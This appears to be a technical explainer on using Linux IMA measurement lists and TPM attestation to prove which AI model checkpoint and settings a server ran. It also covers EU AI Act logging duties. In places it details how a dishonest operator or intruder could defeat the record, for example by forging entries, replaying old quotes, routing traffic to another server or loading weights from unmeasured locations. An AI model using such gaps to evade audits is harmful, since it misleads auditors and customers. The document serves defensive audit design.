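# Tamper-evident records of which software and model files ran in production

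## What the record has to show, and the parts it is made of

A Linux server can keep a list of the files it opens or runs, and a security chip in the same machine can make later changes to that list detectable. The list identifies each file by its digest, the short fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. The same bytes always give the same digest, changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given digest. In practice, a digest identifies a file's exact contents. Researchers at IBM designed these lists in the early 2000s to detect tampered programs. An AI model also reaches a server as files. Its trained weights at one version are stored in a checkpoint, which can be one file or several, and smaller files with settings usually come with it. A company that serves models to customers could use the same kind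 of list as an audit trail of what it had in production, meaning in real use and not just in testing.

### The auditor's four questions

A record is needed because the model that was tested may not be the one that runs in production. Months after an evaluator tests a model and the company approves it, someone may ask whether that model, with those settings, was the one that answered customers. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes the worst case, in which an auditor correctly certifies a property of one model and a malicious provider then puts another into production. Users cannot detect the switch, or distinguish it from an honest mistake such as a deployment script picking up last month's directory.

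Consider one server. On 1 March it starts to run checkpoint A, 160 GB in eight files, which an outside evaluator has tested. On 10 March the company replaces A with a newer checkpoint, B. Complaints come in, and on 14 March the company restores A. In late September a customer disputes an answer from 12 March and asks whether the tested model produced it. That is really four questions:

1. Which files did the server load? It may have loaded all eight files of A, or seven of A and one of B, along with one settings file or another. Settings include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every user's message.
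2. On which machine? A company with a thousand servers may have switched most of them to B and missed a few.
3. From when to when? A was in place both before and after the disputed answer, so proof that the server "ran A in March" is true and useless.
4. For which users' requests? Even a perfect history of one server does not tie the customer's answer to that server.

The people who ask differ in how much they can take on trust. The company's own investigators, working after an incident, can usually assume that their employer is not trying to fool them, but customers, outside auditors and regulators cannot. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes standards for security chips, reports in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that cloud customers now expect continuous remote proof that the machines running sensitive work are genuine and behave correctly.

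### What record-keeping law asks for

The EU AI Act applies its main logging requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring or credit assessment. Article 12 (European Commission online edition) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and "substantial modifications", monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. Article 12 does not mention digests of model files. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

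A switch from A to B could still fall under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. It covers a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the switch fits, the logs have to help someone notice it. A list of digests would do that well, but a line with the model's version name might also satisfy the law. Current logs typically hold version names, along with inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. A version name is a label that someone chose, and it stays the same if someone overwrites the files behind it.

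The technical documentation required by Annex IV, also in the Commission's edition, has the same weakness. It must give the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, the changes over the system's life, and dated and signed test reports. These details connect a test to a version name, but they don't connect that name to particular bytes on a particular server.

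Technical standards will add some detail. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the draft international standard on AI logging, which covers error details, timestamps, component identifiers, and rules on who may read, write or delete logs. A company could use a digest as a component identifier, though VDE lists no such requirement. Rules on who may delete logs help only if the people with that permission are honest. The European draft that builds on the international one, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on log protection and on events that may indicate a substantial modification. Neither standard was final when Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reviewed them in June.

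Article 26 in the Commission's edition requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, which is short for an auditor. A deployer that keeps logs only for the minimum period will have no logs from 12 March when the customer writes in late September. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and Data Protection Report's *EU AI Act* update (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, leaves Article 12 unchanged.

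The EU code of practice for providers of general-purpose models comes closer to addressing the second question. It calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the parameters of unreleased models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The registry is meant to prevent theft. It would show where copies of A and B are stored, but not which copy a server loaded. None of these texts requires a company to keep file digests, so a company that keeps them does so because it wants to be able to prove something later.

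### Why an ordinary log is weak evidence

Suppose the program that serves the model writes "loaded A" to a text file each time it starts. The administrator works as root, the Linux account that can read and change almost anything. Root can open the file, delete the four days of B and adjust the times, and the edited file shows no sign of the change. Copying each line immediately to a second server run by someone else protects the lines already sent, but it does not help if those lines were false when they were written.

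Checking the files on disk is not enough either. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a web server whose configuration file may have the expected contents while a command-line option makes the program read a different file. Similarly, all eight files of A could be unchanged in the usual directory while the server loads B from another.

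The kernel, the core of the operating system, is better placed to keep the record. Programs go through it to open files, so it can compute and record a file's digest before the program uses the contents. This step is called measurement. In Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) does this and keeps a measurement list, an ordered record since the last boot in which each line holds a digest and a file name. On the IMA project's wiki, Kasatkin and mzohar note that only root can read the list. Linux gives root no command to edit it, but an intruder who takes over the kernel can rewrite the list because it is in the kernel's memory.

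For this reason IMA also uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or software equivalent that holds keys and protected registers, including the Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software can change a PCR only by extending it, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value joined to a new digest. The result depends on every earlier digest and on their order. An intruder who arrives after the kernel has recorded B can delete B's lines from the list, but cannot bring the PCR back to a value that fits the shortened list. Only a reboot resets the register. Someone else can therefore detect the tampering from the mismatch between the list and the PCR, although the TPM does not prevent it. IMA also runs on machines without a TPM, but Kasatkin and mzohar point out that those machines lack this hardware guarantee.

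All this assumes that the kernel was sound when it started. Sailer and colleagues argue that an outsider can't trust the program, the kernel or the start-up firmware to report a machine's state, because an attacker may have modified any of them. Their solution is measured boot, which they call trusted boot. A first piece of code that nobody can change measures the next piece before running it and extends a PCR with the digest. Each piece does the same for the next, up to the kernel. Nothing measures the first piece, so the outsider has to take it on trust.

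An outsider also needs a way to read the registers without relying on the machine's own software. The TPM provides this with a quote, a signed statement of its PCR values. The party checking the quote, called the verifier, first sends the machine a fresh random number. The TPM includes that number in what it signs, so the machine cannot reuse an old quote. The TPM signs with an attestation key that it protects, and a certificate links the key to one particular chip, which helps identify the machine. The verifier then checks the measurement list against the signed PCR value and compares the digests on the list with reference values, which are digests that someone has approved in advance.

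That last comparison is only as reliable as the approval behind it. The Trusted Computing Group writes that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. If the evaluator's report gives no digests for A, even a perfect list from the server shows only that the server loaded some 160 GB of data, not that the data was the model in the report.

### Recording and blocking

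Measurement records files without blocking them, so a server with the wrong checkpoint keeps running, and the evidence stays in the list until someone reads it. Secure boot halts start-up when a component fails its check, and IMA's appraisal mode refuses access to a file whose digest or signature is wrong. IMA's third mode, audit, copies file digests into the system's ordinary audit log. Kasatkin and mzohar describe the three modes as complementary and independent, so an administrator can turn on any of them without the others. The choice matters for an audit trail because only measurement extends the TPM's register.

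Blocking is attractive because if a server refuses to open B, nobody has to explain it afterwards. But secure boot produces no statement that an outsider can check. It also needs a rule fixed in advance, whereas outsiders differ in what they will accept, which is why Sailer and colleagues chose to record and leave the judgement to each verifier. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a verifier has to grant or withhold privileges according to the result, and that attestations nobody checks have no effect on security. That is right for a running service, but an audit trail can still be useful if nobody reads it until September. A company that never looks at its lists before then, however, will probably find holes in them.

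### From an IBM paper to the Linux kernel

Sailer and three colleagues at IBM's Watson research centre were thinking partly of outsourcing, where a company that rents computing wants to know that its partner runs the software it promised. Their prototype took about 4,000 lines of code, and their example was a web server that sells books. A typical web server accumulated about 250 entries and one author's workstation no more than 500, so a full account of the running software looked manageable. With one entry per file, checkpoint A would add eight entries.

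The paper calls this "retrospective assurance". A verifier can establish afterwards that a server was sound, but the system cannot promise that the server will stay sound, because it blocks nothing. In the paper's example, a customer checks the server before and after a purchase. Two clean results are not enough, because an attacker could corrupt the server in between and then reboot it into its earlier state, which clears the registers and starts a new list. The paper proposes that the start-up firmware advance a TPM counter that never goes down, and that the kernel put the counter's value into each new list. If the first list is then the opening part of the second, the machine did not reboot between the checks, and the second list includes anything it loaded during the purchase.

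They judged the system better suited to finding integrity bugs than to full verification. They also sorted what a server reads by whether an outsider can predict it. A verifier can compare the digests of program code and fixed configuration files with expected values, but has no expected values for customers' requests or a changing database of orders. A checkpoint is data, but it is predictable in this sense, as are most settings. The requests that users send to a model are unpredictable, which is part of why the fourth question is harder than the first.

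IMA entered the official kernel with Linux 2.6.30 in 2009. That version could measure files, keep a list of the measurements and link the list to the TPM. Linux 3.7 added appraisal.

### Four adversaries

How much a measurement list proves depends on who might have spoiled it. The mildest case is a careless operator who restores seven of A's files but leaves one of B's in place, or who forgets a server. This operator isn't hiding anything, so a list that the kernel writes automatically is well suited to catching the error.

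An intruder with root or control of the kernel may want to hide a hostile program or a doctored checkpoint. Root is enough to falsify ordinary logs. An intruder who controls the kernel can also decide what it measures from then on. The PCR still protects earlier entries, including the one for the program used to break in, if the kernel measured it.

The third adversary is a dishonest cloud host, which owns the physical machine that runs the company's rented virtual machine. Sailer and colleagues assume that the TPM works as specified and is correctly installed, and they exclude direct hardware attacks from their threat model. Those assumptions are fair for an intruder on the network, but a host has the hardware in its own building and often supplies a virtual machine's TPM as software. The Trusted Computing Group adds that a state could compel a cloud provider to deploy compromised builds,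 in which case a bare hash offers no meaningful protection.

The last is a dishonest owner, the company that runs the model and wants the record to look better than the truth. Aguirre and Millet warn of such a provider, who passes the audit with one model and serves another. The owner has root access, chooses the kernel and writes the rules for what IMA measures. It also decides which servers the auditor sees, so it may not need to falsify anything. One server can run A, with a flawless list, while the customers' requests go to another that runs B.

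## How the kernel writes the list and how an outsider checks it

### From opening a file to reading it

When the serving program starts on 1 March and tries to open the first of checkpoint A's eight files, the kernel calls an IMA function named `ima_file_check` before handing over the file. Programmers call a fixed stopping point like this a hook. IMA has other hooks for programs about to run, files mapped into memory as executable code, and kernel modules. Weights are data, so they pass through the file-opening hook, even if the serving program later maps them into memory for reading.

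The hooks lead to a shared function, `process_measurement`, in the kernel source file by Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues, *ima_main.c*. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The kernel compares the request with the policy, which is the administrator's set of rules on what to measure. If no rule covers the file, the program gets it and the kernel adds no measurement.
2. The kernel checks whether another program has the file open for writing.
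3. It reads the whole file and computes the digest, while the serving program waits.
4. It builds an entry from the digest and the file name, appends the entry to the measurement list and extends PCR 10. It normally skips this step if the list already has an identical entry.
5. The open request succeeds, and the program can read the weights.

Because of this order, a hostile program that the policy covers is recorded in the list and the register before its first instruction runs.

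If the kernel fails to compute the digest, `process_measurement` still lets the program use the file unless appraisal is also in force. The code that maintains the list, *ima_queue.c* by Hallyn, Sailer and Zohar, has a similar gap. If the kernel runs out of memory while adding an entry, it sends a message to the system's audit log and leaves both the list and the PCR unchanged. The two still agree, so an outsider who compares them will not notice that a file is missing. On any such error, the 2004 prototype instead extended the PCR with a random value and discarded that value, so every later check failed until the machine rebooted. An auditor today would benefit from asking for the audit log too, although root can edit it.

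### What an entry contains

Root can read the list as text in `/sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements`. With the digests shortened, the entry for A's first file might look like this:

`10 7be2…91 ima-ng sha256:c40d…5f /models/current/weights-1-of-8`

| Field | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PCR number | `10` | The register that the entry belongs to |
| Template hash | `7be2…91` | A SHA-1 digest of the entry's own data, here the file digest and the path |
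| Template name | `ima-ng` | The format of the rest of the entry |
| File digest | `sha256:c40d…5f` | The digest of the file's contents, with the name of the hash function |
| Path | `/models/current/weights-1-of-8` | The path that the kernel used to reach the file |

The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* also describes a binary version of the list, which has the same fields plus their lengths. Verification software normally uses this version.

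The entry has two digests. The file digest identifies the weights, and an auditor compares it with the evaluator's report. The template hash covers the file digest and the path together, and the kernel uses it to extend the PCR, so the register protects the path as well as the contents. In 2004, Sailer and colleagues wrote file names into the list but left them out of the measurement, so an intruder could have relabelled an entry and the list would still have matched the register.

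The path is weaker evidence than the file digest. The IMA documentation warns that the path can be a link and may not show where the file is. If the company always keeps the live checkpoint in a directory called `current`, A and B will appear under the same paths, and only the file digests will distinguish them.

The template name identifies an entry's format, which can vary. The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Template Management Mechanism* explains that an administrator can define a format as a string of field names. A common alternative to `ima-ng` is `ima-sig`, which adds the file's signature if it has one. The `ima-buf` format records data that did not come from a file, such as the kernel version or the command line for a restart. None of the documented fields holds the time of the measurement or the name of the program that opened the file.

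### The first entry

The first entry in the list, `boot_aggregate`, describes the start-up rather than a file. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* defines it as a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which the firmware and bootloader extended during measured boot, before IMA started. The entry links IMA's list to the record of measured boot. A verifier that has the values of PCRs 0 to 9, confirmed by a quote, can hash them and compare the result with the entry. If the hashes differ, the list may come from a different start-up.

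The verifier may also have used the wrong definition of `boot_aggregate`. The kernel's start-up code in *ima_init.c* (Sailer, van Doorn and Zohar) describes it as a hash of registers 0 to 7 only. Drocco, in *ima: extend boot_aggregate with kernel measurements*, later added registers 8 and 9, where a typical bootloader records the kernel's command line and the kernel itself. The addition applies only when the kernel computes `boot_aggregate` with a hash function other than SHA-1, so either range can be correct. Levin proposed adding the change to an older kernel series as well (*PATCH AUTOSEL 5.7 03/30*, 2020), but dropped the idea after IMA's maintainer, Mimi Zohar, asked how attestation servers would then know which registers to include.

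On a machine without a TPM, the file digest in the `boot_aggregate` entry is all zeros. A Linux kernel change by Jonathan McDowell, dated 4 August 2026, renames the entry when IMA starts late in the boot process, so a verifier that looks for the exact name will have to accept both names.

### Why a changed list no longer fits

For each new entry, the kernel sends the entry's digest to the TPM, which computes:

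PCR_new = H(PCR_old || entry digest)

H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The entry digest is the template hash, not the file digest. PCR 10 starts as all zeros after a reboot, so after three entries with digests e1, e2 and e3 it holds H(H(H(0 || e1) || e2) || e3).

Real digests are too long to work through by hand, so this toy example uses three-digit ones. To update the PCR, we write its old value followed by the entry digest, divide the six-digit result by 997, and keep the remainder as the new value. Suppose a server's list has three entries, and the second is for a weights file from checkpoint B.

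| Entry | Entry digest | Joined number | PCR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (after reboot) | | | 000 |
| `boot_aggregate` | 412 | 000412 | 412 |
| Weights file from B | 305 | 412305 | 544 |
| Settings file | 718 | 544718 | 356 |

The TPM now holds 356. An intruder who wants to hide B replaces the second entry with one for the matching file from A, whose digest is 618. A verifier who recalculates from the altered list gets 412, then 857, then 298. The TPM has signed 356, not 298, so the list is wrong. Deleting B's entry instead would give 957, and swapping the second and third entries would give 185.

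With the toy rule, the intruder could make the altered list produce 356 again by changing the last digest from 718 to 776, a number anyone can find with a little arithmetic. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

If two different lists of digests lead to the same PCR value, stepping back through both from the end leads either to two different inputs that gave the same output or to the start of the shorter list. In the first case, someone has found two inputs with the same hash. In the second, the longer list must have passed through the all-zero starting value, so someone has found an input that hashes to all zeros. Both are infeasible with a sound hash function.

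This protects the list against removal better than against addition. Sailer and colleagues note that a corrupted system can still extend a PCR with values of its choice. Root can therefore send the TPM the digest of an invented entry, then give the verifier a copy of the list with that entry in the right place, and the verifier's calculation will succeed. Root would find it very hard to remove an entry for B, but could add one for A without ever opening A, so an entry for A proves less than it seems to.

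### SHA-1 and SHA-256 registers

A TPM 2.0 chip can keep a separate set of PCRs, called a bank, for each hash function it supports. A register in the SHA-1 bank holds 20 bytes and one in the SHA-256 bank holds 32. IMA extends PCR 10 in all active banks, but what it puts into them depends on the kernel.

Older kernels compute one template hash per entry, using SHA-1. They extend the SHA-1 bank with that hash and the SHA-256 bank with the same hash padded with 12 zero bytes. Newer kernels hash the entry's data separately for each bank, so the SHA-256 bank receives a SHA-256 digest. Zohar's 2020 message to Levin dates the switch to Linux 5.8.

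The padding is a weakness because the 12 zero bytes add no protection against SHA-1 collisions. Researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017. A company that wants its records to remain reliable for years should use a kernel that computes separate digests and request a TPM quote of the SHA-256 bank.

Even on newer kernels, the list shows only the SHA-1 template hash, so to check the SHA-256 bank, a verifier has to recompute each entry's digest from its data. It should do the same for the SHA-1 bank. Otherwise an intruder could change the file digest in an entry but leave the old template hash, and the verifier would use that hash and miss the change. According to the IMA documentation, some of the hashed data includes numbers in the server's own byte order, so anyone checking an archived list has to know that order.

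### The verifier's procedure

Sailer and colleagues set out the exchange between the verifier and the server in 2004. With today's details filled in, it has seven steps:

1. The verifier picks a random number that nobody can predict and sends it to the server. The 2004 protocol uses 160 bits.
2. The server passes the number to the TPM. The TPM signs it together with the state of PCR 10, and of any other PCRs that the verifier wants, using the attestation key.
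3. The server reads the measurement list and sends it back with the quote.
4. The verifier checks the attestation key's certificate. It has to belong to the chip in this server, and the issuer must not have revoked it.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number.
6. It replays the list, which means repeating the extend calculation from the first entry, until the result matches the quote.
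7. It compares the file digests with its reference values.

The random number has to be unpredictable. If the operator could guess on 9 March which number the verifier would send on 12 March, they could get a quote for that number while the server's list still contained only A, and save the quote and the list. On 12 March, with B in production, they could send the saved copies, which would pass every check.

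The certificate protects against a different attack, in which the operator forwards the request to another server that still runs A. The signature and list would be genuine but come from the wrong chip. This check works only if the verifier knows which chip is in which server. strongSwan is an open-source networking package that can verify IMA lists. Its documentation page *Integrity Measurement Architecture* describes how the administrator marks a device's attestation key as trusted, and how the device's identity is derived from that key. In its example session, the server received 1,732 IMA measurements and 136 from the start-up firmware, and verified all of them.

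A TPM-backed list lets a checker detect when software removes or changes entries that the kernel has already extended into the TPM, but not when root invents an entry or a compromised kernel never writes one. StrongSwan's documentation also claims that no software attack can compromise such a list undetectably, which is too strong.

### Extra entries at the end

A busy server keeps opening files while it answers the verifier. The TPM signs the PCR at one moment and the server reads the list slightly later, so it is normal for the list to have grown in between. The verifier starts from all zeros, extends that value with one entry at a time, and compares the result with the quote after each entry. It stops when they match, and the quote covers every entry up to that point.

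The opposite problem, an entry in the PCR that is missing from the list, should not arise if the server takes the quote first and reads the list second. In Hallyn and colleagues' code, the kernel appends each entry to the list before it extends the PCR, and it holds a lock throughout so that no other entry can come in between. If the server reads the list first, an entry added before the quote can be in the PCR but missing from the list the server read.

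According to the IMA documentation, there is no advantage in reading PCR 10 directly and sending its value along with the signature. TPM 1.2 returned the register values with the signature, but TPM 2.0 needs a separate command to read a PCR, and the value may change between the two commands. Repeating both commands until their results agree can cause timeouts early in boot, when IMA is measuring many files.

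For an audit trail, it's better to keep the extra entries, though the documentation advises verifiers to discard them. Suppose the server produces a quote just before the serving program opens B's eight files, and it reads the list just after. B's entries are at the end of the list, where the quote does not cover them, and root could have typed them in. The next quote will cover them. A 2026 patch on the Linux kernel mailing list, *Add documentation of exporting and deleting IMA measurements*, describes an agent that replays its stored entries up to the quoted value and holds the rest for the next request. The verifier can also continue from the last PCR value it confirmed instead of starting from the beginning each time.

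### Entries with a hash of zeros

A template hash of all zeros marks a violation, which usually means that the kernel cannot guarantee that the digest matches what the program read. The IMA documentation describes two cases. In an "open writers" violation, a program opens a file for reading while another program has it open for writing, so the contents may change during the measurement. In a "time of measure / time of use" violation, a program opens a file for writing while another has it open for reading, so the contents may change after the measurement. A zero hash can also appear when the policy asks for a digest from fs-verity, a Linux feature that checks read-only files block by block, and the file doesn't have one.

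A program file is less likely than a weights file to change between measurement and use. Linux does not let anyone write to an executable file while it runs, or run one that is open for writing. According to a comment in Sailer and colleagues' *ima_main.c*, this means that the measured file is the one that runs. A weights file has no such protection. If a deployment script is still copying A's third file when the serving program opens it, the kernel adds a violation entry, then measures the file and normally adds an ordinary entry too. The digest in that ordinary entry may not match the bytes the program finally loaded. The kernel does not repeat an "open writers" violation for the same file until the last writer has closed it, so the number of violations does not show how many doubtful reads there were.

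When the kernel records a violation, it writes zeros in the list but extends the PCR with a value whose bits are all ones. According to a comment in the Linux kernel's *ima_api.c*, the purpose is to invalidate the PCR. A verifier that replays the zeros will get a mismatch, so it has to substitute the ones to continue past the violation. An intruder can't use this to disguise B's entry as a violation, because the TPM was extended with B's real entry digest.

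According to the IMA documentation, the verifier decides how far to trust the rest of the list. For an auditor, that decision depends on which file the violation involves. The example in the documentation is harmless, since someone had only used the search tool `grep` on the audit log while the system was writing to it. A violation for one of A's weights files is much more serious because it puts that file's digest in doubt.

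When the 2004 prototype detected a violation, it extended the PCR with a random value, as it did for errors, and the machine could not pass another check until it rebooted. The current approach leaves the response to the verifier, which is more practical on a busy server but makes violations easier to overlook. Zohar raised this problem in a discussion about removing old entries from kernel memory, warning that a saved PCR value that already included the all-ones values used for violations could end up "whitewashing" the list. Venkataramanan (2025), in *Implement IMA Event Log Trimming*, replied that the verifier's replay and the kernel's would treat violations in the same way, and that ordinary software could save the full log for later analysis. That answer is enough only if someone does save the full log, because the confirmed PCR value alone does not show that violations occurred.

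### Mismatches without an intruder

A replay can fail even if nobody tampered with the list. The verifier may have used the wrong rule for the SHA-256 bank, or the server may have read the list before it took the quote. The TPM may also have failed to respond after the kernel appended an entry, which leaves a line in the list that never reached the PCR. The kernel reports this failure in the audit log, but no replay of the full list will match from then on.

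Another cause is kexec, a Linux command that starts a new kernel without restarting the hardware. It does not reset the PCRs, so the new kernel needs the old kernel's list as well as its own. The new kernel keeps the old list only if the administrator built the new kernel with the right option, and it then adds its own `boot_aggregate` after the inherited entries. But the old kernel copies its list when it loads the new kernel, before the switch. According to the IMA documentation, any measurements made between loading and switching are in the PCR but missing from the list.

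Some of these problems can easily be fixed by trying again, but a lost entry or a failed extend normally makes every later check fail until the next full reboot. If that happened to the server on 2 March and nobody checked it before September, the company couldn't prove that its list for 12 March was correct.

### From hundreds of entries to 100,000

Sailer and colleagues tested their prototype with `lrk5`, a rootkit (a set of tools that an intruder installs to keep control of a machine and stay hidden). They measured a clean system before and after the attack. Before it, entry 110 was `syslogd`, the program that writes the system log, with a digest beginning `F969`. After it, that entry was still there, but the list also had a second entry for `syslogd`, number 525, with a digest beginning `4CA3`, because the rootkit had replaced the program with its own version.

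It was a single test with a known rootkit. The second digest alone did not show an attack, because an ordinary software update would also have added one. The new version was suspicious because its digest did not match any approved program. If the company copies checkpoint B over checkpoint A's files and the server opens them, the list will also show a second digest under each path, and the auditor will need the digests of both checkpoints to interpret it.

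The lists in 2004 had a few hundred entries, which was short enough for a person to read. A desktop machine that had run for about a week had 500 to 600, including 60 to 100 for shell scripts and related files. Sailer and colleagues measured whole files partly to keep the list readable. They compare this with Terra, which hashed a virtual machine's disk in blocks and produced about 20 MB of digests for 4 GB of data. At that rate, checkpoint A would need 800 MB of digests instead of eight entries, and a changed digest would identify a block of the disk instead of a named file.

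Lists are much longer now. According to the IMA documentation, a reasonable policy should produce about 5,000 entries at boot, and up to 100,000 as the machine stays in use. A badly written policy that measures constantly changing files, such as those in `/var/log`, can produce hundreds of thousands. Software can easily find A's eight entries in such a list by digest, but nobody will spot them by eye. In 2004, measuring a tiny new file took about 5.4 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent adding the entry and extending the PCR. At that speed, 5,000 entries would add about 27 seconds to a boot.

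Long lists also use kernel memory, which the kernel could not free while it kept every entry until the next reboot. Zohar (2026), in *integrity: subsystem fixes for v7.2*, introduced a way to remove entries, and warned that this breaks remote attestation unless someone preserves the removed entries and makes them available. The PCR value in the TPM still depends on every removed entry, but the entries can't be recovered from it. If the company removes the entries from early March and loses its copy, the verifier can no longer replay the list from the start.

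## Getting model files and settings into the list

### Why the built-in policy misses the weights

Checkpoint A's files get entries only if a rule in the IMA policy covers them, and the rules that come with Linux may well not. IMA normally has no rules unless the administrator chooses a built-in policy at start-up. The usual choice for measurement is `tcb`, short for "trusted computing base", which means the parts of a system that its security depends on. *IMA Policy*, in the IMA documentation, lists the `tcb` rules, which cover programs, code libraries, kernel modules, firmware, IMA policy files, and any file that root opens for reading.

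An inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests, usually runs under its own low-privilege account so that an intruder who takes it over does not become root. When the server opens the weights, no `tcb` rule matches, because the files are data and the reader is not root. The list will include the server program and its libraries, but not the 160 GB of weights that determine its answers.

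Under the same policy, if an administrator runs a checksum tool on A's directory as root, each of the eight files gets an entry, whether or not the server ever opened it. Someone who tests the set-up by computing A's digests as root and then searching the list for them will find all eight because the test itself created the entries. The result doesn't show that IMA records the model when the server loads it.

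Some servers run as root, especially in containers, and then `tcb` happens to cover weights on an ordinary disk. If the company later moves the server to a safer, non-root account, entries for the weights will stop without an error message.

Keylime is an open-source tool that collects and checks IMA lists from many machines. The demonstration policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* is narrower than `tcb`. It covers programs, libraries and kernel modules, but not data files, even those that root reads.

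### A policy for a model directory

A rule consists of an action, such as `measure` or `dont_measure`, and conditions that must all hold. Rules cannot contain paths because, as the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* explains, a file can be anywhere and can have several links. The administrator therefore can't write "measure everything in `/models/current`" and has to use some other property that the model files share.

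Suppose that a deployment account, number 1500, owns the model files and nothing else. A shortened policy could look like this:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fowner=1500
dont_measure fsmagic=0x9fa0
dont_measure fsmagic=0x62656572
dont_measure fsmagic=0x01021994
measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MODULE_CHECK
measure func=FIRMWARE_CHECK
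measure func=POLICY_CHECK
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=0
```

The first line covers the weights. `FILE_CHECK` is the hook that runs when a file is opened, and `fowner=1500` selects files that belong to the deployment account, whoever opens them. The `^` makes the rule match whenever a file is opened with read access. Without it, the rule wouldn't match when a program opened the file for both reading and writing.

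The next three lines skip `/proc`, `/sys` and tmpfs by their file system type numbers. The "files" in `/proc` and `/sys` are views of kernel data, and tmpfs keeps its files in memory. The remaining lines repeat rules from `tcb` because a policy file in `/etc/ima/ima-policy` replaces the built-in policy. A full version would also repeat the other exclusions.

Rule order matters because the kernel uses the first `measure` or `dont_measure` rule that matches. If the model rule came after the tmpfs exclusion, the kernel would not measure weights that a deployment script had copied into memory.

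Ownership is only one way to select the files:

| Selection | Condition | Covers | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File owner | `fowner=1500` | That account's files on any file system | Files that root copied in and still owns |
| File system | `fsuuid=…` | Everything on one partition | A checkpoint on another partition |
| Security label | `obj_type=…` | Files with one SELinux label | Files with the wrong label |
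| Reading account | `uid=990` | Everything the server reads | A server that runs under another account |

A file system's identifier is typically a random number, so a rule with `fsuuid` may need a different value on each server. SELinux, a Linux security system, attaches a label to every file and process. Rules that use these labels can separate weights from logs more finely than rules based on ownership. However, according to the IMA documentation, a rule with a label that no longer exists can stop Linux from booting, even if the administrator tested the policy successfully earlier. A malformed or empty policy file also prevents booting.

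The first three methods depend on someone marking the model files correctly. If the server loads B from an unmarked location, those rules may record nothing. A rule for account 990 tracks the program instead, so it would record B, along with Python code and settings files. It is the best of the four for an audit trail, although it needs more exclusions.

An auditor also needs to know the policy, because B's absence from the list is meaningful only if a rule would have recorded it. The `POLICY_CHECK` rule records the digest of a policy file when the kernel loads it, and the company can then hand over the file with that digest. If the server had no policy file at boot, the first policy that root loads later replaces the built-in one. Otherwise, later rules are added at the end, where they cannot override an earlier match. An appraisal rule for `POLICY_CHECK` makes the kernel accept only signed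 policy files, so root can't type in extra rules as text.

### Rules that match too much

The IMA documentation advises measuring only stable, mostly read-only files with known contents, rather than every file that any program opens. Rules that cover constantly changing files can produce millions of entries, each of which can take 300 bytes, and the verifier has to process all of them. Most of that work is useless, since nobody has an approved digest for today's log file or can recover the file's contents from its digest.

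Broad rules also cause more violations, because only files under a measurement rule can produce them, according to a comment in the code by Sailer and colleagues. If the `uid=990` rule covers the server's log, a violation for A's third weights file can go unnoticed among harmless ones for the log.

The company can put logs, caches and users' uploads on a separate partition and exclude it with a `dont_measure` rule placed before the general `measure` rule. A checkpoint stored on that partition would then not appear in the list, so an auditor should read the `dont_measure` lines at least as carefully as the `measure` lines.

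### Where the weights sit

Even a well-written rule works only if the server gets its weights by opening a file. The table assumes a rule covers the file wherever one can.

| Source of the weights | What IMA records |
|---|---|
| Local disk | The file's digest, and a new one if a program on the server changes it |
| tmpfs (memory) | Nothing under `tcb`; otherwise the same as a local disk |
| Network file system | The digest at first opening, but perhaps not later changes |
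| User-space file system | A digest that may not match what the server reads |
| A file opened for direct I/O | An entry with zeros for the file digest |
| A raw disk device | Nothing |
| Download straight into memory | Nothing |

Some operators copy weights to tmpfs before they start the server because reading from memory is fast, but IMA policies usually exclude tmpfs. On the linux-integrity mailing list (2025), the IMA developer Roberto Sassu explained that a tmpfs volume starts empty and the running system fills it, so he saw its contents more as a matter of run-time integrity than of what the machine loads. That reasoning suits temporary files, but not a checkpoint that the server loads from tmpfs. If a deployment script running as root copies the checkpoint there, IMA will at best record the file on disk.

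A file on network storage can change without being measured again. In Sailer and colleagues' code, the kernel normally rechecks a file after a local program that was writing to it closes it. If another machine replaces the bytes on the file server, there is no local writer, so the kernel may keep treating the file as already measured, and it won't record a violation. It is safest to copy the checkpoint to a local disk first and measure it there.

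User-space file systems (FUSE on Linux) let an ordinary program supply the contents of files. Companies use them to make cloud storage look like a directory. The IMA documentation calls them inherently untrusted because the server may later read different contents from those present at opening. If root mounted the file system, the kernel hashes the file again at each opening because it can't detect changes. This requires another full read of the checkpoint, possibly over the network, and the FUSE program can still supply different bytes afterwards. Until recently, it was hard to write a rule that applied to only one FUSE program. According to the Linux kernel's change history, Jann Horn added the `fs_subtype` condition for this in October 2025.

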